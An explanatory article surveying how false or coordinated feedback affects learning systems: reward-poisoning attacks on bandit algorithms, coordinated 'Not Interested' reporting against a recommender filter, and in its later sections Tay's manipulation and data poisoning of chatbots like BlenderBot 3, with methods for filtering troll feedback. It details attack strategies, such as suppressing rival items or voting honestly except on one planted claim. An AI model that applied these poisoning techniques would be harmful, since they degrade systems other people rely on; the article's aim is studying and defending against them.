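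In a separate test in which OneRec-V2 handled every request, likes, comments and other interactions rose by 9.6% to 31%, but views of new ("cold-start") videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Lite. The team calls this a critical challenge. Part of the reason may be that the reward has no bonus for uncertainty like UCB's, but the test compared whole systems, so it cannot isolate the cause.

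Real feedback can also come from fake accounts. The scoring rule limits each viewing to a score of at most +1, even if the video is left running all night. But the rule compares each account only with its own past viewing, so a fake account can give a video the highest possible score by skipping nearly everything else and playing that video to the end.

### Steering a bandit with false rewards

In the UCB example, suppose the new story is good and gets 8 clicks from its first 100 views. A rival's bots then view it 420 times without clicking. The new story's score drops from 18% to 5.9%, and the older story takes its place. The same 420 views would have lowered the older story's click rate only from 5% to 4.8%. After the older story gets about 1,700 more views, its bonus has shrunk enough for the new story to return. Honest clicks can then restore the new story's score unless the bots come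 back.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how little an attacker would need to alter rewards to make such a change last. The attacker sits between the users and the algorithm, sees which item the algorithm chose and what reward it earned, and can alter the reward before the algorithm receives it. The attacker aims to make the algorithm choose an inferior target item in almost every round. The paper measures the attack by the total size of the alterations.

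The attacker lowers the rewards of the target's rivals, because raising the target's own rewards would require a change in every round in which the algorithm chose the target. Whenever the algorithm tries a rival, the attacker subtracts just enough to keep the rival's average below the target's by a safety margin. A good bandit algorithm tries items that look inferior only about log T times in T rounds, so the attacker rarely has to intervene, and the total amount subtracted also grows only with log T.

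For UCB, Jun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm chooses anything other than the target in at most

(K − 1)(2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T)

rounds, where K is the number of items, σ measures the noise in the rewards and Δ₀ is a margin that the attacker sets. With two items and Δ₀ equal to σ, the limit is about 106 rounds out of 100,000 and only 147 out of ten million. In a simulation with two items, ε-greedy chose the inferior one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. UCB chose it in all but two of ten million rounds, against 156 without the attack.

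These results assume more access than an outsider normally has. Jun and colleagues suggest that an attack could happen where a large system matches rewards to choices or passes them to another module, which would require an insider or an intruder. They also let the attacker lower a reward by any amount, whereas an attacker can do no more to a click than delete it. They leave bounded rewards to future work. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) further reduces the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB, to the order of √log T, but its attacker also sees and alters real rewards.

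*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a more realistic attacker, who uses fake accounts. This attacker cannot change honest feedback but can add a limited number of records with valid values, such as one-star ratings. For each rival of the item being promoted, the attacker waits until the algorithm has tried it a certain number of times, then adds a batch of the lowest possible ratings for that rival.

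The attack lasts because UCB's bonus rises very slowly while an item is not being chosen. In the version that Zeng and colleagues analyse, the bonus in round t is proportional to √(log t / n), where n is the item's number of records, so the time needed to overcome a fixed deficit grows exponentially with n. They prove that a sufficiently suppressed rival will, with high probability, not be chosen again before round exp(nδ₀²), where δ₀ is a parameter that the attacker sets. With δ₀ = 0.1, that bound is about round 22,000 for a rival with 1,000 records and about round 485 million for one with 2,000. Fake records lower the rival's average and, because they count towards n, also shrink its bonus.

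The number of fake records needed grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Zeng and colleagues extend the analysis to ε-greedy and to Thompson sampling, another common bandit method. Their proof for UCB requires the lowest valid rating to be well below the target's true average. This limits how far the proof applies to clicks, because no record can be lower than "no click" and few readers click on most stories. But they cite later work in which an attack succeeds even when the target's average is at the bottom of the scale.

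Their attacker can also submit ratings for items that the algorithm never showed. A feed can prevent this by accepting reactions only to items it has displayed to that account. This restriction would not stop the bots in the example, which react only to items they are shown.

### Algorithms that tolerate some corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, looked for bandit algorithms whose performance declines only gradually as false feedback increases. One motivating case is click fraud, in which bots repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it to make a competitor's advertisement look better.

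They assume that each item has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, and that an adversary can alter rewards by a total of C. This total is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any item's reward, so with clicks C is at most the number of rounds with false reactions. The adversary knows the history and the algorithm's probability of picking each item, but must decide on the changes before the algorithm picks. This covers simple bots, because their owner can set a rule such as "click on the target and ignore everything else" in advance.

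The basic algorithm shows all items in rotation and permanently eliminates one when its average reward falls below another's by more than their combined margins of error. A few false rewards at the start can make it eliminate the best item. If the operator knows C, the total amount of false reward, the algorithm can compensate by widening each item's margin by C/n, where n is the number of times the item has been shown. Suppose two stories have click rates of 5% and 3%, and C is 50. The extra margins alone then prevent a decision until each story has had 5,000 views, even if no bots are active.

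To avoid paying for protection it may not need, the site can run two copies of the algorithm. The fast copy uses ordinary margins. The slow copy handles a random one in C rounds, so on average it meets only about one unit of corruption, and any item it eliminates is also removed from the fast copy. If C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues use about log T copies, each handling roughly half as many rounds as the one before. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is then at most of the order of

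Σ [(K · C · log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δ(a)] · log(KT/δ)

where the sum covers every item a except the best, and Δ(a) is the gap between its average reward and the best item's. Without corruption this is only slightly worse than UCB's guarantee, and it grows in proportion to C.

Lykouris and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with logarithmic regret on honest data, some attacks of size C can cause regret of order C. Such an algorithm rarely rechecks an item that looks inferior, so well-timed false rewards can hide the best item for a long time.

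The guarantee is weak at the click rates of a news site. If two stories have click rates of 5% and 3%, always showing the worse one would lose 20,000 clicks in a million rounds. If bots make 1% of the visits, C can reach 10,000, and the term K · C/Δ alone comes to a million, far above that maximum loss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is informative only below about 200 false reactions. The algorithm may do better in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it. Like Yan and Van Roy's bound for shops, this bound limits total damage but does not protect individual items.

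Honest change also counts as corruption in the model. Lykouris and colleagues cite building work that makes a restaurant temporarily less attractive and spikes in internet searches after unpredictable events. A news site needs to follow such spikes quickly, so it faces the same trade-off as a shop whose prior slows its response to honest and false ratings alike.

Later work has improved the regret bounds. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) put the regret caused by the total corruption C in a separate term that is no longer multiplied by the time horizon T. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes this form as the standard benchmark since then. For contextual bandits that predict rewards from d features with a linear formula, as LinUCB does, the best possible regret is on the order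 of d√T + dC, up to logarithms. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends the approach to ranked lists that users read from the top.

*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers a wider range of prediction models, but its bound grows with √(TC), where T is the number of rounds and C is the number of corrupted rounds. For 100 corrupted rounds in a million, √(TC) is 10,000, whereas an additive bound would contain a term proportional to 100.

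*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026) comes closer to the conditions of a news feed. It allows the true rewards to change over time and treats those changes separately from corruption. Its attacker can also see the chosen item and its true reward before altering anything. The loss from corruption is still of order dC, which matches the known lower limit. But the algorithm needs the value of C in advance, as does the one in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026), which leaves the case of unknown C to future work. An operator can only estimate how many false clicks will arrive. The guarantee no longer applies if the estimate is too low, and new items take longer to evaluate if it is too high. With C set to 500 instead of 50, the two stories above would each need 50,000 views, which may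 be more than they attract before they are out of date.

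## The "Not Interested" button: what a small coordinated group can do

Many feeds also let users object to a recommendation, usually with a "Not Interested" button in a menu. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, pressing it on Instagram hides the post's author from that user, and the system then tries to show that user less content like the post. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) proposed a recommender that also pools these reports to set a safety limit for everyone. Five of that paper's six authors then studied how a coordinated group could misuse the design. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) presents this study as an audit to carry out before any platform adopts such a system.

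### How reports set the filter

The recommender works in two stages. A filter gives each video i a risk score r(i, u), the predicted probability that user u would report it as unwanted. The filter keeps the video only if

1 − r(i, u) ≥ λ

where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A higher λ removes more videos. A separate ranker then orders the remaining videos by predicted watch time and shows the top 20.

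The platform chooses λ by conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past data to keep the average rate of some error below a limit. Here the error is recommending an unwanted video. The platform sets aside a calibration set of Q users whose reports it has recorded, and measures each user's risk as the share of their recommended list that they reported. It then picks the lowest λ for which

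Q/(Q + 1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α

R̂(λ) is the average risk of the Q users when the threshold is λ, and α is the highest average risk the platform will accept. The term 1/(Q + 1) accounts for the next user by assuming they would report everything, since the platform knows nothing about them. If the next user comes from the same population as the calibration users, the expected share of unwanted videos in their list is at most α. This holds no matter how poor the risk predictor is, but a poor predictor makes the filter remove more videos.

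A strict filter may leave fewer than 20 videos. The recommender fills the gaps with videos that the user has already watched for longer than a set minimum without reporting them. The minimum is necessary because some people report a video only on the second viewing. Without it, the recommender exceeded its risk limit in tests.

When new reports arrive, the platform recomputes only λ. It does not retrain the ranker or the risk predictor, so the update takes little compute. A report can therefore make the filter stricter, but it does not change the score of the reported video.

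### Ten users in a thousand

Suppose the platform calibrates on 1,000 users with α set to 0.025, and honest users report 2% of what they see at the current threshold. The average risk is 0.020, or 0.021 after the correction for the next user, so the threshold passes. Now ten of the 1,000 users report everything they see. The average becomes

(990 × 0.020 + 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.0298

or about 0.031 after the correction. This is over the limit, so the platform has to raise λ for everyone. If the ten go on reporting everything that remains, a threshold passes only when the honest users' average has fallen to 0.014. With 25 such users, no threshold would pass.

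De Toni and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If K users coordinate and report an average share r_adv of their own lists, the risk limit for honest users drops from α to

α − K/(Q + 1) · r_adv

or to zero if this is negative. In the example it drops from 0.025 to 0.015. The attack therefore doesn't break the guarantee. Honest users see even fewer unwanted videos than the platform promised, but the stricter filter also removes videos they would have enjoyed.

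Ten users have this much influence because honest reports are rare. The table shows how the same ten would change the average, before the correction, at different rates of honest reporting.

| Share of videos that honest users report | Average risk without the ten | Average risk with the ten | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.208 | 4% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.030 | 49% |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.012 | about 500% |

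Real users are closer to the bottom row. In a month of data from Kuaishou, the short-video company, only about 29% of sampled users gave any negative feedback. Of the 7,601 users kept for the 2025 paper's analysis, 60% reported fewer than one video in 1,000, and only 4% reported one in 100 or more. Reporting takes several taps, and De Toni and colleagues suggest that many people skip a video they dislike instead. They also found that people who report often in good faith disproportionately affect the threshold, which can make the filter stricter than most users need.

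### The Kuaishou experiment

The audit used KuaiRand, a public dataset of Kuaishou activity from April and May 2022. The version prepared for the earlier paper covers 5,657 users, about 118,000 videos and more than three million views. The researchers picked calibration users at random and simulated how they would report if they worked together. One percent of the calibration users was about 40 people.

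A report stops counting once the filter has removed the video, so attackers do best to report the videos that the filter would remove last. The researchers compared five strategies:

- LowRisk reports the videos with the lowest risk scores, which only the platform can normally see.
- Likes reports the videos with the most likes, on the assumption that popular videos have low risk scores.
- TopRanker reports the videos that the ranker places highest.
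- Tag reports every video in one category.
- Random reports videos at random, for comparison.

Except under Tag, each attacker reported 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw.

The main measure of damage was normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which scores how well a list puts the most relevant items first. It divides each item's relevance by log₂(position + 1), so that items further down the list count for less, and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. Another measure was recall, the share of a user's relevant videos that appear in the top 20.

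Forty attackers who reported at most 1% of what they saw reduced nDCG for honest users by up to 20%. This assumes they used the LowRisk strategy, which requires knowing the hidden scores. When 0.2% of users, or about eight people, reported 10% of their videos, LowRisk reduced nDCG by about 10% and recall by about 60%. In the same setting, the Likes strategy, which needs only public information, reduced nDCG by about 2% and recall by about 10%.

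Attackers without the scores had little effect if they reported less than 1% of what they saw. When they reported 10%, every strategy did noticeable damage, but few honest users report that often, so the attackers would stand out. De Toni and colleagues assume that a platform would detect and remove users who report an excessive share of videos. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a few dozen people with inside knowledge could do serious harm, but weaker evidence that ordinary users could do so unnoticed. Attackers might be able to estimate the scores, since earlier research has copied other recommenders by querying them repeatedly.

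Most of the loss came from repetition. With 1% of users following LowRisk and reporting 10% of their videos, honest users had already seen up to 80% of the videos recommended to them. The simulation could not show how people would respond to such a feed. If they pressed "Not Interested" out of boredom, the filter would exclude even more videos.

### Trying to suppress one kind of video

The Tag strategy was also used to test whether a group could make a category of videos rarer. The category lost about as much exposure when attackers reported every video in it as when they reported the same number of videos at random. The calibration formula depends on how many videos people report, not which ones, so the group could make everyone's feed worse but couldn't choose whose videos disappeared.

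A stricter filter can still affect some categories more than others. In a test without attackers, users reported two categories equally often, but the risk predictor scored them differently. As a result, when the platform aimed to halve unwanted content, one category lost nearly 30% of its exposure while the other's stayed fairly stable. Attackers who force the filter to tighten could therefore hurt some creators more than others, but the predictor's errors determine which creators those are.

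The protection also depends on the platform not retraining the predictor on the false reports, since retraining could raise the targeted videos' risk scores. Other feeds already use such reactions to rank individual posts. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* explains that X predicts how likely a user is to mark a post "not interested", mute its author or report it, and lowers the post's score accordingly. Social Media Today gives the weights as −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. If X trains those predictions on users' reactions, a campaign against one author could reduce that author's reach directly.

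### A separate threshold for each user

De Toni and colleagues propose applying the calibration formula to each user's own history, which gives each person their own threshold, so attackers who report everything affect only their own feeds. They tested this with 1% of users following LowRisk. Compared with a shared threshold under the same attack, nDCG for honest users was up to 0.3 higher, recall was up to 0.4 higher, and the number of repeated videos fell by about 99%. On average, the filter replaced only about 1.5 of the 20 videos. Some of this gain probably arises because honest people who report a lot no longer affect other users' feeds, and the comparison does not separate this effect from the protection against attackers.

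Personal thresholds create another cold-start problem for new users, because each user needs enough records of their own. Q now counts only that user's records, and 1/(Q + 1) has to be at most α even if the user has never reported anything. This takes 39 records with α at 0.025 and 999 with α at 0.001.

When each user has a separate threshold, one user's reports also no longer protect others. Someone who skips unpleasant videos without reporting them has a measured risk of zero at every threshold, so once they have enough history, the formula selects the most permissive filter for them. Under a shared threshold, they would benefit from other people's reports, though only crudely, because those reports would make the filter stricter for everyone.

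For new users, De Toni and colleagues suggest starting with a default risk limit or borrowing one from friends or people with similar behaviour. Borrowing restores some of the mutual protection, but anyone who can pass for a similar user could exploit it, as fake profiles do in shops. A platform could instead keep the shared threshold and filter out unreliable reporters, if it can tell them apart from honest users who report a lot.

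### When coordination is manipulation

In 2023 the US National Vulnerability Database listed coordinated negative feedback on Twitter as a software flaw. Its entry, *CVE-2023-29218*, describes groups of accounts that together unfollowed, muted, blocked and reported a target account to lower its reputation score in the recommendation algorithm. According to the entry, people exploited this in March and April. Twitter disputed the classification, replying that letting such reactions affect the ranking was a "conscious design decision". Both descriptions can be accurate, because blocking an abusive account and joining a campaign to silence somebody send the algorithm the same signal.

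Research on algorithmic collective action studies how users can coordinate changes to the data they control so that an algorithm treats them, or someone they support, more favourably. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, examined whether fans could promote a new song by adding it to their own playlists. They took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had used and trained it on a public collection of a million Spotify playlists. Each simulated fan added the song once and changed nothing else.

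How often the model recommended the song depended mostly on where fans placed it in their playlists. The most effective strategy for small groups was to place it directly after the least common song in each playlist. Few other playlists show the model what usually follows that song, so a single example can be enough to teach it. Attackers gain the same advantage from rare "Not Interested" reports. When fans using this strategy controlled 0.025% of the training playlists, or about 245, the model recommended the new song up to 25 times as often as its share of the playlists would suggest, which was 40 times as often as an average song with the same number of appearances. Placing the song at the same fixed position in every playlist had almost no effect. Fans need to estimate how common each song is to use the strategy, but with public streaming counts, a group controlling 1% of playlists achieved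 over 85% of the effect it would have had with full information.

Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, the new song replaced a relevant recommendation in fewer than 15% of cases, and no particular artist bore most of the loss. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner contrast the strategy with attacks that use fake profiles, because here real listeners make a small change to playlists they actually use. But one person with many playlists or an already famous artist could use the same technique, as they acknowledge, and the training data would look the same.

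Sincerity does not cleanly separate protest from manipulation either. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses users who deliberately interact with content beyond their own interests so that the recommender serves a minority better. Their reactions don't accurately reflect their tastes, yet the paper finds conditions under which this improves recommendations for some users without worsening them for others, and also benefits the platform. It describes such coordination as often a form of "algorithmic protest".

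Review bombing is harder to judge. People coordinate negative reviews of a product, often a game on Steam, after a controversy or to protest a company's policies. The reviewers may be real customers who are sincerely angry. Their reviews help buyers who care about the company's conduct but mislead those who want to know whether the game is good.

A group's effect on other users is a better guide than its sincerity. The playlist fans do little harm to other listeners, while the attackers in the Kuaishou simulation spoil everyone's feed. An operator can also measure this effect by recalculating its recommendations without the suspected group's feedback. But it must identify the group first, and it still has to make a value judgement when the group aims to harm someone, as in a boycott.

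Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Its second paragraph, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 34*, requires them to consider the design of their recommenders and the effect of "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation". The word "including" suggests that manipulation by real users can count too. But platforms must also assess risks to freedom of expression, and discarding every coordinated protest may create such a risk.

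The Act leaves much of this distinction for others to define. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that coordinated manipulation and fake accounts appear in the introductory recitals only as examples of what companies should consider. In December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok after Romania's presidential election. Its announcement, quoted in the University of Groningen's *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, cited the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation" of TikTok's recommender. Because that charge concerns inauthentic activity, the case may not settle how platforms should treat real users who agree on what to report.

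## BlenderBot 3: separating helpful users from malicious ones

Clicks and "Not Interested" reports change which existing items a feed shows, while feedback on a chatbot changes what it writes. A chatbot's users also supply half of every conversation, in addition to the ratings. In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot on a public website, partly to find out how well a model could learn from its users. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes the chatbot, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and store facts about the person it was talking to. Adults in the United States could use it after agreeing that Meta might release their conversations for research.

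Developers often pay crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks, to hold practice conversations and judge replies. Shuster and colleagues turned to the public instead, arguing that paid work becomes too expensive at scale. They added that crowdworkers talk largely about what researchers instruct them to, so their conversations may not match what the public wants from a chatbot, especially as that changes.

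A later analysis supports the second reason. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested the classifier that screened BlenderBot 3's messages for unsafe content. It scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on four older datasets, but 51 on the BlenderBot conversations. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because the classifier had already blocked the unsafe replies it could recognise. Retraining it on labelled BlenderBot conversations raised the score to 98. The public supplied these conversations, but crowdworkers labelled them.

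Microsoft's Tay had already shown how the public might abuse such a system. CNN (2016) reported that the chatbot, available through Twitter, Kik and GroupMe, posted racist and misogynist messages less than a day after its launch in March 2016. Some users had found that it would repeat whatever they typed after "repeat after me", and others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. A program can echo a sentence without learning from it. CNN also wrote that Tay picked up new language from the people it talked to, but did not explain how. Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a "coordinated attack" on a "specific vulnerability", which, as The Next Web (2016) noted, it did not identify. These reports are therefore only weak evidence that users' messages retrained Tay, though they clearly show that users could make it say terrible things.

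### From thumbs to training

BlenderBot's users could give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, a menu let them mark the reply as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam-like, or bad for some other reason. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Because it did not learn during conversations and Meta planned to retrain it in large batches, there was time to filter the data.

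Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. About 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Crowdworkers rated a sample of the replies and approved of 90% of those that users had liked, 82% of those without a reaction, 46% of those marked as inappropriate and 38% of those marked as off topic. People can disagree about a reply in good faith, so these figures don't show how many votes were malicious.

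The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of roughly 30% of conversations. Crowdworkers approved of only 46% of users' messages in these conversations, compared with 75% in the others. Users' votes were much better than their messages. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the liked replies in adversarial conversations and 92% in the others, so someone who insults a chatbot may still rate its answers honestly. The mix of users also depended on publicity. A small advertising trial before the launch had attracted far fewer adversarial conversations, while many people who came after the launch wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta itself.

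To train an improved model, BlenderBot 3x, the team first built a reward model that classified replies as good or bad. The table shows how often different versions of the reward model agreed with crowdworkers on replies that all three annotators had rated the same way.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 thumbs from users, before reserving some for testing | 80.7% |
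| The same, without users who disagreed too often with a model | 82.0% |
| 22,928 labels from crowdworkers, before the same reservation | 88.8% |
| Filtered thumbs and crowdworker labels | 89.2% |

The paid labels therefore produced a more accurate reward model, even though there were only about a quarter as many of them. However, the test used crowdworkers' verdicts, which favours a model trained on crowdworkers' labels.

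The reward model then labelled the bot's replies in the logs, including those that nobody had rated. Training made the good replies more likely. For the bad ones, the team used Cringe loss. At each word of a bad reply, this method samples another word to which the model assigns a high probability, and trains the model to make that word more likely than the original. The team then had the improved model write new replies, labelled those too, and repeated the process.

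After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the replies good, against 85.3% for the original model. Public users liked 3.47% of the new model's messages and 2.12% of the old one's. These gains don't isolate the value of the thumbs ratings, because the reward model had also been trained on paid labels and safety datasets. A comparison on a smaller, three-billion-parameter model gives a better idea of it. At the start, the full reward model rated 83.3% of the smaller model's replies as good. Training directly on users' thumbs ratings raised this to 85.1%, and using a reward model trained only on those ratings raised it to 89.5%. Using the full reward model raised it to 90.4%, though the same reward model was then used for both training and scoring. The thumbs ratings therefore helped considerably once a model had generalised from them. Training the bot to imitate what people had typed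 lowered its score to 79.0%.

Improving the bot's conversation did not make it safer. In the most adversarial conversations, the share of safe replies from the smaller model fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. That share rose above 99% when the team added examples in which the bot changes the subject in unsafe conversations. The model then changed the subject too often, so the team also added examples of when not to.

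### Judging examples and judging users

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the companion paper to BlenderBot 3, compares ways to remove bad feedback. It calls good-faith users helpers and careless or malicious ones trolls. In its benchmark, SafetyMix, simulated users label real messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Each training set has only 200 messages, about ten per user. In the main test, half of the users are trolls who give the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels are wrong.

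The defences in the table below, apart from soft bootstrapping, rely on cross-validation:

1. Split the labelled messages into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a model on the rest and use it to predict the missing labels. Repeat this for each part, so that every message gets a prediction from a model that has not seen its label.
3. Compare each prediction with the user's label.
4. Remove suspicious data. An example-level method removes each message on which the model and the user disagree, or flips its label. A user-level method calculates how often each user disagrees with the model and removes everything from users above a threshold. A combined method removes those users and also the individual disagreements of everyone else.
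5. Train a model on the cleaned data and use it to clean the validation set, a small reserve that shows when to stop training. Then train the final classifier.

Because most of the data comes from other people, the second step checks each user mainly against everyone else. If the model is right 70% of the time, it will disagree with about three of a helper's ten labels and about six of a troll's. Ten labels from the same person are better evidence of who is wrong than a single disagreement.

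A softer method, called PURR, gives each example x the score

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g

where f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.5, a label with f = 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.4 if they average 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the first and remove the second.

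Ju and colleagues tested the final classifiers on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The table gives error rates with no trolls, with the half-troll mix described above, and with "gaslight" trolls, who send only cunningly worded unsafe messages and label them all safe. Soft bootstrapping, an example-level method, blends the user's label with the classifier's prediction during training.

| Method | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
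|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Perfect removal of bad data | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| Flip suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users and examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 30% |

The combined method reduced errors most against ordinary trolls, but about 46% of the data it removed should have been kept. Removing whole users was cruder, since a troll who lies 80% of the time still gives useful labels the other 20%. It also raised the error rate from 4% to 6% when every user was a helper, because it mistook honest people for trolls. Even perfect removal left an error rate of 8% with ordinary trolls, because the classifier had less data to learn from.

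No method did better than ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. Nobody in these training sets labelled the cunning unsafe messages correctly, so the cross-validation models had no examples to teach them that such messages were unsafe. Ju and colleagues consider this kind of troll realistic.

The researchers also tested the methods on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Soft PURR identified low-quality messages more accurately than a method that judged each message alone. This supports user-level filtering, but the test covered what people typed, not whether they voted honestly. The best evidence on real votes is the modest gain in Xu and colleagues' reward model, from 80.7% to 82.0%. Those votes suggest that assuming half of users are trolls is much too harsh.

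User-level filtering, like the influence limits that shops can place on new accounts, needs a track record. It reveals little about someone who has voted only once, and an attacker can exploit this by spreading votes over many new accounts.

### When the trolls are in the majority

Cross-validation treats disagreement with other users as a sign of bad faith. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) objects that this fails when most users are coordinated trolls. If 90% of users are trolls who reverse 95% of their labels, and helpers make mistakes 5% of the time, then 86% of all labels are wrong. A model trained on these labels learns the reversed rule, so the helpers are the ones who disagree with it. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it trains a language model several times just to clean the data.

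Ilagan's remedy borrows from essay grading, where several graders mark the same essay and a statistical model corrects for their habits. Several users rate each message, and latent class analysis then infers the labels from the ratings alone. It assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden clusters and that each user has a fixed probability of rating a message "safe" in each cluster. The fitting algorithm starts with a guess at these probabilities, calculates which cluster each message probably belongs to, re-estimates the probabilities from that, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

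For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carl rate many messages. Ana usually disagrees with Ben and Carl, who usually agree with each other. The algorithm finds one cluster with 80% of the messages and another with 20%, and estimates these probabilities:

| User | Says "safe" in the larger cluster | Says "safe" in the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 5% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% |
| Carl | 20% | 80% |

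All three now call a new message unsafe. To compare the clusters, multiply each cluster's share by the probabilities of these three ratings:

larger cluster: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.0288

smaller cluster: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0038

The message has a 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0038) = 88% chance of belonging to the larger cluster.

It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which cluster is safe. If the larger cluster is safe, Ana is a helper, the other two are trolls, and the message is probably safe although all three called it unsafe. If the larger cluster is unsafe, Ana is the troll, and the ratings are equally consistent with this. Ilagan resolves the ambiguity by assuming that most messages are safe, which should be true of any decent chatbot's replies but can still be false in a small batch. A similar assumption would be risky for judging users' messages as good or bad,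 since crowdworkers approved of fewer than half of the users' messages in BlenderBot's adversarial conversations. An operator could instead label a few messages itself and see which cluster they fall into.

Ilagan tested the method with 50 simulated users and 200 messages, each rated by five users. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method inferred the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When the same share answered mostly at random, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the vote. The method can reverse the answers of consistent liars, but random answers provide no information. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare his method directly with Ju and colleagues', so he supports his claim that it does better under a coordinated majority with reasoning rather than a direct test.

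The method needs five labels per message instead of one. BlenderBot users rated replies in their own conversations, so to get the extra labels, Meta would have had to show those conversations to other users, which raises privacy concerns. A group that wants to plant one claim could also lie only about that claim and vote honestly on everything else, so that its members would look like helpers.

### Training newer models on real conversations

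Later researchers have looked for feedback in what people write to a chatbot, because few press a feedback button. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of their messages, users asked for another attempt and added some feedback, such as a request for more detail. They expressed praise in only 1.25%.

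A model can use such a follow-up to rewrite the answer that the user found unsatisfactory. Jin and colleagues used the pairs of original and rewritten answers for preference tuning, which makes a language model more likely to give approved answers and less likely to give rejected ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, released by Meta in 2024, and also gave it a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. An AI judge preferred Llama's answers to ChatGPT's original ones in 32.5% of cases before training and 52.0% afterwards. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

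Most of this gain did not depend on what users had said. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing the feedback, training on the results still raised the figure from 32.5% to 46.3%. Users had also commented on ChatGPT's answers, which the team replaced with new ones from Llama before training.

Most of the improvement came from filtering. The method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with the filter, but only 2.5 without it. The filter used reward models to discard rewrites that scored below the original and examples of low overall quality. It judged examples rather than users, and Jin and colleagues count feedback that departs from "common expectations" as a form of noise. Someone with unusual but sincere wishes may therefore have less influence on the model. Data from 1,268 users also produced better results than the same amount from ten.

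Real conversations can also train the reward model. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models with four and eight billion parameters, trained on real conversations without pairs of answers ranked by annotators, matched or beat conventional ones on standard benchmarks. They also outscored some with 70 billion parameters. By contrast, BlenderBot's reward model did better with paid labels, though the data and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The benchmarks test how well a reward model recognises good answers but not whether it can withstand users who lie.

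Ju and colleagues had left open whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of learning. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with simulated users and small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each of the 127 runs simulated between two weeks and a year. The model attempted 30 tasks a day and retrained every night on the attempts that a judge accepted. One kind of judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction but never saw the result.

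Some simulated users politely thanked the model for failed attempts, though none lied. An early version of the judge counted these thanks as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse, although the accepted lessons remained clean, and by day 60 they did no better than a model that judged its own work. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons.

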